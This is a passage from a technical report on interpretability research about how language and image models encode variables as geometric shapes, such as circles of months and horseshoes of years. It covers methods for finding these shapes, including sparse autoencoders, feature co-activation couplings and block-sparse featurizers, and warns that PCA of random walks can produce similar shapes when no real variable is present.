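Here v and c define a line in the plane, and the index M is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around any such line. The band's width is a fraction ε of the points' typical distance from the line, and Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. Suppose a plane holds two properties, each on its own axis, and every token has exactly one of them. If half the tokens have each property, the line along either axis contains half of the points, so M is at least 0.5. The program finds the best band by gradient descent, starting with a smoothed version of the condition that a point lies in the band and sharpening it over 10,000 steps.

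An irreducible cloud should have a high S and a low M. For seven tight clumps evenly spaced on a circle, one for each day of the week, the narrow band around a line can cover two clumps but not three, so M is 2/7, or 0.29. The mutual information is lowest when the plane is rotated so that its horizontal axis runs through one day. The other six days then form three pairs with equal horizontal positions. Because the vertical position identifies the day, the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the horizontal position, so S is 1.95 bits.

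Neither score is specific to rings. The same exact calculation, leaving out noise and the grid, gives an S of about 2.5 bits for seven tight clumps scattered at random in the plane, and M is often still 2/7. The scores can rule out a cloud that is really two variables, or a set of alternatives spread along separate axes, but a person still has to notice that the clumps are in calendar order.

To rank the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, Engels and colleagues averaged each score over four planes (components one and two, two and three, and so on) and multiplied S by 1 − M. The weekday cluster came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. If the ranking were random, three given clusters would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 times, so the scores do reflect something that the circles share. But the researchers had already found the circles by eye and used the ranking as a check. Combining the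 two scores differently moved the weekdays to 8th and the years to 12th but dropped the months to 105th.

Most plots of the other high-ranking clusters show patterns by token. In the clusters for "such" and "B", the points also seemed to sort partly by the next token. Nobody has interpreted these clusters as named variables. Engels and colleagues wrote that they did not know why they had found so few interpretable cases. They may have failed to understand some of the high-scoring clusters, or their clustering may have been too weak. Most such features may also need more than the two dimensions that the scores cover, or there may not be many to find. Which explanation is right matters to anyone hoping to find unnamed variables, but the search results don't settle it.

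### Capture, shattering and dilution

In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues took up the possibility that the clustering was too weak. They start from a picture in which an activation is a sum of points, each from one of a few manifolds out of a very large number:

x = Σ_{i∈S} f_i(m_i),

where S is the small set of manifolds in play, m_i is a position on manifold i, and f_i places that position in activation space. They use it as a working model and do not claim that real networks satisfy it exactly. Two numbers describe each manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is how many coordinates it takes to say where on the manifold a point lies, and its embedding dimension is the size of the flat space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 2, and a helix has 1 and 3.

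In their terms, an SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of features, no larger than the embedding dimension, reproduces every point on it to within a small error. The strengths of these features then vary smoothly as the point moves, like coordinates. The alternative, tiling, has two forms. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, so a Monday feature is off whenever a Tuesday feature is on. In dilution, several features are active at every point, the set changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group reproduces all of it.

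Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is guaranteed if the dictionary contains k entries that span the manifold's k-dimensional space, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two entries in the whole dictionary have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more. This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix. Features that tile a circle exceed it, since neighbours have a cosine of 0.98 when there are 32 of them. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder that picks features step by step, whereas a real SAE computes all the feature strengths in one pass.

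They found dilution in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19, using 500 million tokens, and tested them on nine manifolds located with labelled prompts, including colours, ages, years, temperatures and formality. For each manifold they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The share of variance explained kept rising well after the number of features passed the manifold's embedding dimension, then levelled off. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some features that were active for years with a particular last digit and others that encoded the decade. A label like "years ending in 7" would be accurate for a last-digit feature but would not reveal a curve running through all the years. Goodfire's plain-language account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives a similar example from the temperature manifold,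 where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other.

Methods that use points instead of directions, such as Rumbelow's partitions, cannot avoid the problem, because each point represents a combination of properties. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such points lie away from the manifolds of the individual properties. For example, if a token's activation is the sum of a weekday vector and a perpendicular hour vector of length 2, every point near real data lies about 2 away from the weekday circle. Covering every combination of day and hour takes 168 points but only 7 + 24 = 31 directions, because a day direction can be added to an hour direction.

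### Grouping by which features are active together

Bhalla and colleagues argue that features' directions are a poor guide to which ones share a manifold. Features that jointly capture a manifold may be perpendicular, like the axes of a map, and features that each cover a small part of it may point in different directions if those parts are far apart. The researchers instead look at which features are active on the same tokens, but simple counts of how often features appear together can be misleading. A feature for court names and a feature for Latin phrases may often appear together only because both occur in legal documents.

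Their remedy is the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets made of many small interacting parts and which neuroscientists later fitted to recordings of nerve cells. Let s_i be +1 if feature i is active on a token and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive features the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i ).

The term h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling J_ij is zero exactly when features i and j are independent given the states of all the other features. For example, if a feature for legal text explains why the features for court names and Latin are active together, the coupling between those two is about zero.

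With only two features, the coupling is J = ¼ ln[(p₁₁ p₀₀)/(p₁₀ p₀₁)], where p₁₁ is the share of tokens on which both are active, p₀₀ is the share on which neither is, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the shares on which only the first or only the second is. Suppose each feature is active on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, both are active on 1% of tokens and J is 0. If both are active on 5%, J is 0.71, and if both are active on only 0.1%, J is −0.63. A group of features that captures a manifold should therefore have positive couplings, a shattered manifold should have negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture.

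To fit the couplings, Bhalla and colleagues predict each feature's state from all the others, with a penalty that pushes weak couplings to zero. They then use a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks to group the features by the size of J, ignoring its sign, so features that tend not to be active together count as related just as much as features that tend to be active together. They keep a group only if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its features' strengths, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

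They tested this on artificial data with known manifolds. The benchmark has 48 manifolds, six variants of each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled each manifold to the same average size and placed it at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample is the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 entries on two million samples, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once, depending on the run.

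By their measure, capture was best with about four active features and worse with fewer or more. Four is surprisingly few, because the eight types have embedding dimensions between 1 and 4. Four manifolds drawn at random therefore span ten or eleven dimensions on average, which four features cannot fully reproduce. The couplings gave a more plausible range, separating the manifolds most clearly at roughly 8 to 16 active features. With fewer, the SAE shared features between manifolds, while with more, several groups formed for a single manifold. When the researchers decoded activations through the groups that the couplings picked out, they recovered the original shapes for all eight types, even where the SAE had not captured them.

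The benchmark shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it is much easier than text in one respect, because each manifold is present in one sample in twelve. If ten features tile a manifold, each is active on about one sample in 120, and two independent features this common would coincide about 70 times in a million samples. Never seeing them together is clear evidence that they tend to exclude each other. Suppose instead that one token in a thousand is a weekday and each day has its own feature. Two independent features that rare would coincide once in 49 million tokens, so finding no overlap in a few million tokens is not evidence of exclusion. The method could therefore almost entirely miss a cleanly shattered rare variable, and would have to rely on neighbouring features that overlap.

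### Five ways to measure which features belong together

Bhalla and colleagues tested the measures on three known manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B (colours, days and temperature), using the three best features for each. A good measure should give high values for pairs of features from the same manifold and low values for pairs from different manifolds.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
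| Decoder cosine similarity | the directions of the dictionary entries | did not recover the three groups |
| Pearson correlation | the strengths of two features across tokens | did not recover the three groups |
| Pointwise mutual information | how much more often two features coincide than chance predicts | less clean than the two below |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one feature is active when the other is | clean separation |
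| Ising coupling | co-occurrence with all other features held fixed | clean separation |

This result counts against the clustering that Engels and colleagues used, but it rests on nine features, and the way they were selected may have biased the comparison. If the three best features came from the same one-at-a-time procedure, each was chosen for explaining what the earlier ones had left over. That favours features that point in different directions, which cosine similarity fails to group. Since cosine similarity had found the weekday circle in two models, the safer conclusion is that grouping features by similar direction works in some cases and not in others. Conditional co-activation also did as well as the Ising model and is far simpler to compute, so it isn't clear that the Ising model is needed.

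Without labels, the Ising procedure found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in an SAE with 32,768 features. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, whose features lie on a manifold that Bhalla and colleagues interpret as uncertainty in scientific text, specifically the degree of error and imprecision in measurements. This is an unnamed variable in the weaker sense, since scientists have plenty of words for measurement error but nobody had thought to write a probe for it. The interpretation is a good hypothesis to test, but there is less evidence for it than for the weekdays. People chose the name by looking at the texts along the manifold, there is no equivalent of calendar order to check it against, and the steering experiments covered only manifolds that the researchers had built from labelled prompts.

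Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, and some also have university posts. They call grouping after the fact "a workaround, not a solution", because features that respond to several things at once blur the couplings, and the groups can be no better than the tiling they start from. Goodfire also said it was working on new architectures for finding manifolds, so it had some stake in the conclusion that SAEs were the wrong tool, although the argument for that conclusion doesn't depend on who made it.

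### Learning the groups during training

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026), another paper largely from Goodfire, introduces a new architecture called the block-sparse featurizer, which replaces the single directions of an SAE with blocks of directions that switch on and off together. Each block has b directions, and an ordinary SAE is the case b = 1. The strengths within a block may be positive or negative, so a block with b = 2 can reach every point on a circle. The model uses only a few blocks for each activation, but training does not push it to use fewer directions within a block.

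Selection depends on a block's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared strengths. A block with strengths (3, 4) has norm 5, and one with strengths (4.5, 0) has norm 4.5. If only one block may stay, it is the first, even though the second contains the largest single strength. Rotating the axes inside a block changes the strengths but not the norm, so selection does not depend on which axes are used.

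Fel and colleagues built three versions. The vanilla version computes strengths with a learned linear map and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. The Grassmannian version does the same, but it makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to compute the strengths and to reconstruct the activation. The group lasso version shrinks all the blocks with a penalty on the sum of their norms. It sets blocks whose norm is below a threshold θ to zero and multiplies the strengths in each remaining block by 1 − θ/norm. With θ = 1, the block (3, 4) has norm 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2).

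On artificial sums of manifolds like those in the earlier benchmark, the best-matching block reproduced between 93% and 97% of a manifold's variance, compared with 99% for a method given the answer and 53% for an ordinary SAE. This comparison doesn't show how a good grouping of SAE features would have scored. If the SAE is treated as a set of blocks of size one, a single feature has to represent a whole manifold, and a single direction can explain at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle.

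The mixture of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues used scored 38%, because it assigns each activation to one region, while each activation in this test is a sum of points from several manifolds. When Fel and colleagues added up the contributions of the regions instead of averaging them, the score rose to 88%. They present this as a heuristic, since the modified method no longer corresponds to a proper statistical model. Real activations probably also contain several concepts at once, so assigning each one to a single region should be a weakness outside this test too.

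Real networks offer no correct answer to compare with, and a larger block always reconstructs at least as well as a smaller one. Fel and colleagues therefore measured how many bits it takes to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because fewer items have to be identified. Choosing 8 blocks of three directions out of 1,000 takes about 64 bits (log₂ of the number of possible choices), while choosing 24 separate features out of 3,000, which gives the same number of strengths, takes about 198. But larger blocks also have more strengths to transmit. On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the message was shortest with between two and four directions per block, and every block version beat the SAE. Blocks allowed up to 16 directions still used only about three on average.

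They also revisited the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers had earlier found neurons there that respond to curves at particular orientations, and SAE features had filled in some of the gaps between them. A single block covered all orientations from 0° to 360°. Its contribution traced a loop that went round once as the curve turned through a full circle, plus weaker loops that went round two and three times. The three loops accounted for 89% of the block's variance. The loop that goes round twice has the same value for a curve and for the same curve rotated by 180°, which would explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180°.

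Curve orientation was a known variable, so that search tested the method. The search in DINOv3 was open-ended. One block covered a range from cabbage to cauliflower, and others responded to the lighting and shadows in a scene. To check the lighting blocks, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun around them, and the blocks tracked the illumination in the same way for different objects. This is stronger evidence than reading examples because the researchers controlled the variable directly, which is possible for few variables in text.

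Others have taken up the idea. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) comes from a group that had first tried to recover manifolds from SAEs already trained on vision models. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies blocks to models that control robots, where variables such as the position of the robot's hand naturally have several coordinates. The blocks also represented the state of the task and the robot's progress on it.

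However, a group of features that activates together does not necessarily represent a single thing. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) shows the image patches that most strongly activated one selected group in a plain block-sparse model, and the patches came from unrelated regions. The example is a single group from a small model with 75 groups. The paper proposes tying groups to objects that people have marked in the training images, but this requires human labels, which the search for unnamed variables was meant to avoid.

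## Why language statistics produce circles and curves

Weekdays and months form circles in models that differ in size, design and training data. Karkada and colleagues trace these circles to how often words for times appear near one another in text. Much of their argument is exact mathematics, and it also predicts bends that aren't visible in a plot of two components.

### From word counts to vectors

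Let P_i be the probability of picking word i at random from a text, and P_ij the probability of finding words i and j together within a short window. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalized co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry is 0 for two words that co-occur as often as expected by chance, 0.67 for two that co-occur twice as often, and −2 for two that never co-occur. For pairs near chance, the entry is almost the same as the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), but that logarithm is awkward to fit because it is minus infinity for pairs that never co-occur.

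Word embedding models such as word2vec give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Training pulls together the vectors of words that occur together and pushes other pairs apart. Karkada and other colleagues had shown that this is approximately equivalent to finding vectors w_i whose dot products w_i·w_j match M_ij as closely as possible. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and the rescaling factor is its eigenvalue. The best match uses the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as coordinates, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

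Running PCA on the vectors of a few words, such as the months, is equivalent to doing the same calculation on those words' block of M, with the average removed. The twelve-by-twelve block for the months therefore determines the shape PCA will draw. This is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce M and M has no negative eigenvalues. For Wikipedia text, about as many eigenvalues are negative as positive. Karkada and colleagues show that the shapes survive under a modified assumption, but they can usually predict only the relative sizes of the components, not their overall size.

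### Why the months become waves

The symmetry assumption is that M_ij = C(d), where d is the number of months between i and j, counted the shorter way around the year. January and February should then appear together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December. In the block of M for the months, each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front.

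Take a wave with n cycles per year, which gives month j the value cos(2πnj/12), and multiply it by row i of the block. The months d places ahead of i and d places behind it have the same C(d). Because cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, their two contributions add up to 2C(d) cos(2πnd/12) cos(2πni/12). The last factor is the wave's own value at month i, and it appears in every term of the sum. What remains is the same for every row:

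λ_n = Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/12), summed over the twelve shifts d = 0 to 11.

So the matrix only rescales the wave, which makes the wave an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_n. The sine wave with n cycles has the same eigenvalue by the same argument, so PCA returns the two waves as a pair with equal variance. If the pair with n = 1 comes first, PCA places month j at a point proportional to (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12)), and the twelve months form a circle in calendar order.

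The proof requires only that the counts depend on the interval, so it is not specific to months. The form of C determines which wave has the largest eigenvalue. When C falls off smoothly as the interval grows, the slowest wave does.

### A worked example

Karkada and colleagues found that the month counts fit an exponential decay. A mention of April near January may refer to the coming April or to last year's, so they add up the decay over all the years:

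C(x) = Σ_m exp(−|x + 2m|/σ).

Here x runs from −1 to 1 over one year, so a month is 1/6. The parameter σ sets how quickly the association fades. With σ = 1 (six months), C is 1.31 for a month with itself, 1.16 for neighbouring months, 0.96 for months three apart and 0.85 for months six apart.

If the year contained many evenly spaced dates, the variance along each component of the wave with n cycles would be proportional to 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²). At σ = 1, the first circle would have (1 + 4π²)/(1 + π²) ≈ 3.7 times the variance of the second harmonic, the pair of waves that go round twice a year. With only twelve months, the exact sum gives a ratio of 3.5. The first circle then accounts for 61% of the variance among the months and the second harmonic for 17%, while four faster waves share the rest. With many dates, the ratio stays between 1 and 4 for any σ.

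The second harmonic is not negligible, so the months lie on a ring bent like a saddle rather than on a flat circle. The third principal component rises and falls twice a year, with an amplitude of about half the circle's radius. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had already seen such a bend when they replotted the weekday and month circles of Engels and colleagues in three dimensions. The bend is not visible in a plot of only the first two components.

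### Years, which do not come round again

A sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, breaks the pattern of shifted rows because the first and last years have neighbours on only one side. If C is exponential, the eigenvectors of the matrix can still be found exactly in the limit of many years. They are again sines and cosines (with a constant subtracted from the cosines), but their frequencies are not whole numbers.

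With σ = 1, now half the length of the sequence, the first wave completes about two-thirds of a cycle across it and the second slightly more than one. The first component therefore rises through the middle of the sequence and turns back a little near the ends, while the second is high in the middle and low on both sides. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe. The ripples come from the third and fourth components, which are faster waves with about a fifth and an eighth of the first component's variance. The curve a model uses to count characters before a line break has similar ripples.

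The same mathematics explains why linear probes can easily recover dates and places from language models. A sum of sines of increasing frequency can approximate a straight line, and the probe's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of components it can use. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this rate on Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020. A probe that recovers the year or the latitude is therefore weak evidence that a model has built a timeline or a map by reasoning about history or geography, because word counts are enough for the probe to succeed.

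### Checks on word embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues counted how often the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia (2.72 billion words of text) occurred together within windows of up to 16 words. They estimated σ from these counts, not from the embeddings, so the curves they drew were predictions. The word embeddings followed these curves closely. For the years, plotting any two components against each other gave the looping curves expected from two sine waves of different frequencies.

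But they obtained the embeddings by computing the matrix's eigenvectors directly, so the circle has to appear if the counts have the symmetry. The agreement instead helps show whether real counts have the symmetry and whether language models, whose training the proofs don't cover, have the same shapes.

Co-occurrence counts depend only approximately on the interval between two dates. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years, and May is displaced from its position among the months because the word "may" is mostly a verb. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month calculation on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words and kept only the uses of "may" that were probably the month, about a sixth of the total. The average for each interval then accounted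 for 87% of the variation in the individual month pairs. The predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine of 0.96, against 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. However, the first circle had only 2.3 times the variance of the second harmonic. This suggests that the association fades over about two months in this sample, or that the exponential, which fits badly for a month paired with itself, is not quite the right form.

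Karkada and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776", and found the same loop and horseshoe. This comparison is mostly visual, and the model has structure that the theory leaves out. It reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. May sat off the circle at every layer when the prompt was the word alone, but this distortion faded from layer to layer when the full sentence made it clear that May is a month.

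Geography is a harder case because US states are not evenly spaced and the equations have no simple solution. Karkada and colleagues assumed that two states' co-occurrence depends only on the distance between their centres, and solved for the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map. Similar patterns appeared in Wikipedia embeddings, a Google text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma, they had to skip the first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others.

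### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

The months form a circle even when their co-occurrences with one another are removed, so phrases such as "from March to April", the simplest explanation for the circle, aren't needed to produce it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they edited the matrix instead. They set the whole block of entries for pairs of months to zero, the value for unrelated words, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (May was again left out of the PCA), and their dot products closely matched the erased entries.

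The explanation is that many other words have a season. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that each such word i has a favourite time of year t_i and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P_i (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on t_i − t_j, so the symmetry no longer has to be assumed. It follows from the shared variable t.

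Suppose 1,000 words peak in frequency at times spread evenly over the year, and each is 1.5 times as frequent as usual at its peak and half as frequent as usual six months later. Then M_ij is roughly ⅛ cos(2π(t_i − t_j)/12), where t_i and t_j are the words' peak times in months, and the yearly wave has an eigenvalue of 1,000/16 = 62.5. The block for the twelve months contributes only 12/16 = 0.75 to that eigenvalue, so erasing it moves each month about 1% towards the centre of the circle without changing their order.

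The repair depends on compression. In the simple theory, vectors long enough to reproduce the edited matrix exactly would also reproduce its zeros. Shorter vectors can keep only the strongest shared patterns. The season is one of these, so the months return to the positions determined by the other words in the vocabulary.

In a smaller version of the test, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. The months still formed a circle. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months fell in no clear order. This is a useful control, but the researchers chose the seasonal words by how strongly each word's association with the months varied over the year, a score that already uses the order of the months. The test on the full vocabulary involved no such selection, so it is the stronger test.

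This is good evidence for an underlying variable in the text. If the circle came only from pairs of months, it would have disappeared, but a common cause that affects thousands of words would still produce it after the loss of any few of them. The variable may not be exactly the date, because weather, school terms and holidays all follow the calendar, and word counts don't distinguish them. Some of the regularity in the text also comes from the world, since people ski in winter, so "word statistics" and "world variable" are not always competing explanations. Deleting the sentences that pair months would be a stricter test, since it would also remove the months' pairings with other words in those sentences. Karkada and colleagues cite an earlier study that deleted sentences to test analogies such as king to queen and man to woman, and the analogies survived.

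### Chords and stars

A shift along the calendar is an example of a symmetry, a rearrangement of the words that leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged. Storan and colleagues extend the theory to any group of rearrangements, meaning a set in which combining two rearrangements, or undoing one, always gives a rearrangement in the set. Each group has its own basic patterns, which take the place of sines and cosines. The embedding consists of these patterns, and the text affects only how large each one is.

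Their new case is music, using the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords). Moving every chord in a progression up by the same number of semitones gives the same progression in another key, and a mirror operation swaps major with minor. If neither operation changes how often chords occur near each other, the theory predicts two interleaved circles with the same radius, one of major chords and one of minor chords. Storan and colleagues counted these co-occurrences in 371 Bach chorales. A matrix with both symmetries has 19 free numbers, against 300 for an unrestricted one, but it accounted for 82% of the variation in the counts. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the actual ones, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels.

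In this case the leading pair goes round five times as the chords climb the twelve semitones, rather than once as the slowest wave would. Each semitone is therefore a turn of 150°, and a fifth, which is seven semitones, is a turn of 1,050°, or 30° short of three full turns. This makes chords a fifth apart neighbours, so the ring is the circle of fifths, which musicians use to describe which keys are closely related. Someone who didn't know any music might well dismiss the ring because its order does not match the pitch of the chords.

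Storan and colleagues also tested the symmetry on held-out chorales. The symmetric model, fitted to 12 chorales, predicted the chord positions in the others with a cosine of 0.89, while matching that with raw counts took about 50 chorales. A similar test could help with an unnamed variable, because a correct guess about its symmetry should predict new text better than the raw counts do when data are scarce.

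The last case is the sphere of stars mentioned earlier. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the basic patterns are spherical harmonics. The first three are the x, y and z coordinates of a point on a sphere, and the next five vary twice as fast. The theory therefore predicts these five patterns in addition to the sphere, and Storan and colleagues found them in the published activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model. Components 1 to 4 mostly held the first group, though one of these components separated stars from constellations, and components 5 to 8 mostly held the second. Five of the seven models they checked had this ordering. The cosine with the true positions was 0.92 for the first group and 0.73 for the second, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled stars.

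It is less certain that the sphere came from word counts. Storan and colleagues looked for it in 24 astronomy books and kept the four whose counts correlated with the true angles between stars. These four gave a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled stars. Selecting books this way favours a positive result, although it doesn't guarantee the full pattern. The Wikipedia sample, 130 times as large, showed no trace of the sphere. Storan and colleagues estimate from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much star-guide text would give a sphere as clear as the model's, and a large model could easily have read that much. But a model could also learn the positions from catalogues that print each star's coordinates, and the shape would look the same.

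### Correlated words share space

In the pentagon example at the start of this report, overlap between directions caused errors. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlap can help when words tend to occur together. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress each record into a few hundred dimensions and rebuild it. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of "December" adds to the evidence for "Christmas". This usually helps, and Prieto and colleagues call it constructive interference. It also lets the network use smaller weights, so it is more common when training penalizes large weights, as language model training usually does. When a chunk contains all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas"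 nearly cancel.

The effect is strong for rare words. The network could barely recover "Beatles" when it was the only word in the record, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of real records that contained it.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, as they did in the raw records. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the circle faded and each month moved to its own direction, while the Roman numerals stayed in order for longer. The circle saves space in this setting, so it is unnecessary when the network has enough dimensions. In word2vec, by contrast, training rewards dot products that match the co-occurrences, so the circle persists at any size unless someone edits the counts. It isn't clear which of the two a language model resembles more, and it may depend on how common the word is.

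Circles can also arise where no words occur together more than others. Prieto and colleagues trained one network on modular addition and another on questions about the 1,000 largest US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so no pairs were correlated. The first network still represented its numbers on circles, and the second laid out its cities as a map, because the tasks required those quantities. When they kept only the two map coordinates and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy on the cities was 93%, compared with 98% for the intact network. Without the coordinates it was 22%. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrences in the data, which would distinguish shapes produced by co-occurrence from shapes produced by computation in small networks. In a language model, the months both occur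 together and figure in calculations, so the check cannot show where their circle came from. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, make a related distinction between concepts that share dimensions to save space and concepts that share them because they are related.

### Distance along the curve

If a concept lies on a bent curve, it matters what distance in activation space means. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as hues with the angle between them or years with the number of years between them. They assume that each value has its own point on the curve and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth function g of the squared distance, falling as the distance grows. All vectors have length 1, so two of them at a small distance d are separated in activation space by

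‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the corresponding step between values. Summing these steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is the distance travelled in the concept times this constant, however much the curve bends. Straight-line distance is not proportional to distance in the concept, because a chord cuts across the bends.

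Modell and colleagues tested whether points along such a curve are in the right order, using the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 from the SAE cluster that Engels and colleagues had found. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the distance from 1900 to each year along these links. Ranking the years by this distance almost perfectly matched the calendar order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. The procedure needs labels only to choose the starting point and check the order, so it could also order the values of an unnamed variable.

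The exponential decay that fits the months and years conflicts with the smoothness assumption. An exponential has a sharp corner at distance zero, so the squared separation in activation space shrinks in proportion to d rather than d². With σ = 1, a path of length 1 measures 4.4 in activation space when divided into ten steps and 14.1 when divided into a hundred. If the decay were exactly exponential, the curve would have no definite length. A real model can represent only some of the waves, which smooths the corner, but the constant then depends on how many it represents.

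### What the theory leaves open

Modell and colleagues also suggest that the ripples could exist because later layers use them, a reason that doesn't depend on word counts. The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activation. If the curve is nearly straight, a weighted sum can recover the value itself and little else, but if the curve winds through more dimensions, a weighted sum can also recover squares, cubes and other functions of the value. However, according to Karkada and colleagues, the same ripples appear in word embeddings, which have no later layers.

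The theory predicts a circle of months whether or not anything in the model uses it, so finding the circle does not show whether it is used. Karkada and colleagues see how a model computes with these shapes as a separate research programme. Llama-3.1-8B holds the months in a circle but adds them in base 10, which is a reason to study the shapes and the computation separately.

The derivation also starts from a list of words and their order, which a search for unnamed variables doesn't have. Inferring a variable from a curve is less reliable than deriving the curve from a known variable, because PCA also produces sinusoids from random walks, which have no such variable. The proofs cover only fixed word vectors, but language models adapt their activations to the context, as the case of May illustrates. A variable that a model computes from a whole passage, such as whether the narrator is lying,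 may have no list of words whose counts would give it a shape.

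## What the same methods find when there is nothing to find

PCA on a random walk through a high-dimensional space produces smooth waves, even though every step of the walk goes in a random direction. Clustering returns clusters from any cloud of points, and a sparse autoencoder trained on a network with random weights returns features that people can name. Interpreting an unexpected shape therefore requires knowing what each method produces from data with no meaningful structure.

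### Random walks become cosines

Let x_t be the position after t steps, with x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t, where the random step ξ_t has length about 1. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two points on the path is about equal to the number of steps between them.

Three points show what PCA does with this. Suppose two perpendicular steps lead from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1). The points sit at −0.71, 0 and 0.71 on the first principal component, which accounts for 75% of the variance, and at −0.24, 0.47 and −0.24 on the second. Plotting the second component against the first gives an arch.

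For a walk of n points, PCA needs the eigenvectors of the matrix of dot products between the points, after subtracting their average. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, show that this matrix has a simple inverse (for sequences that average to zero, which are the only ones left after the subtraction). The inverse turns a sequence u into 2u_t − u_{t−1} − u_{t+1} at each interior point, and into the difference from the only neighbour at each end. Now try the cosine

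u_t = cos(πk(t − ½)/n).

The two neighbours of u_t add up to 2cos(πk/n)u_t, by the same cosine identity used to derive the waves for the months. The inverse therefore multiplies the whole sequence by 2 − 2cos(πk/n), and the half-step shift makes this hold at the ends too. So the cosine is an eigenvector, and the k-th component of a random walk is a wave that makes k/2 cycles from start to finish. In a long walk, its share of the variance is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first twelve hold about 95%.

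Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, checked this with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The plots closely matched the predicted Lissajous curves, which are traced by a point whose horizontal and vertical positions oscillate at different frequencies. The first two components give a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The second and third give a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. The steps can come from any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, provided they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. The activations for a list of twelve months or a hundred years in a 4,096-dimensional space could easily meet that condition.

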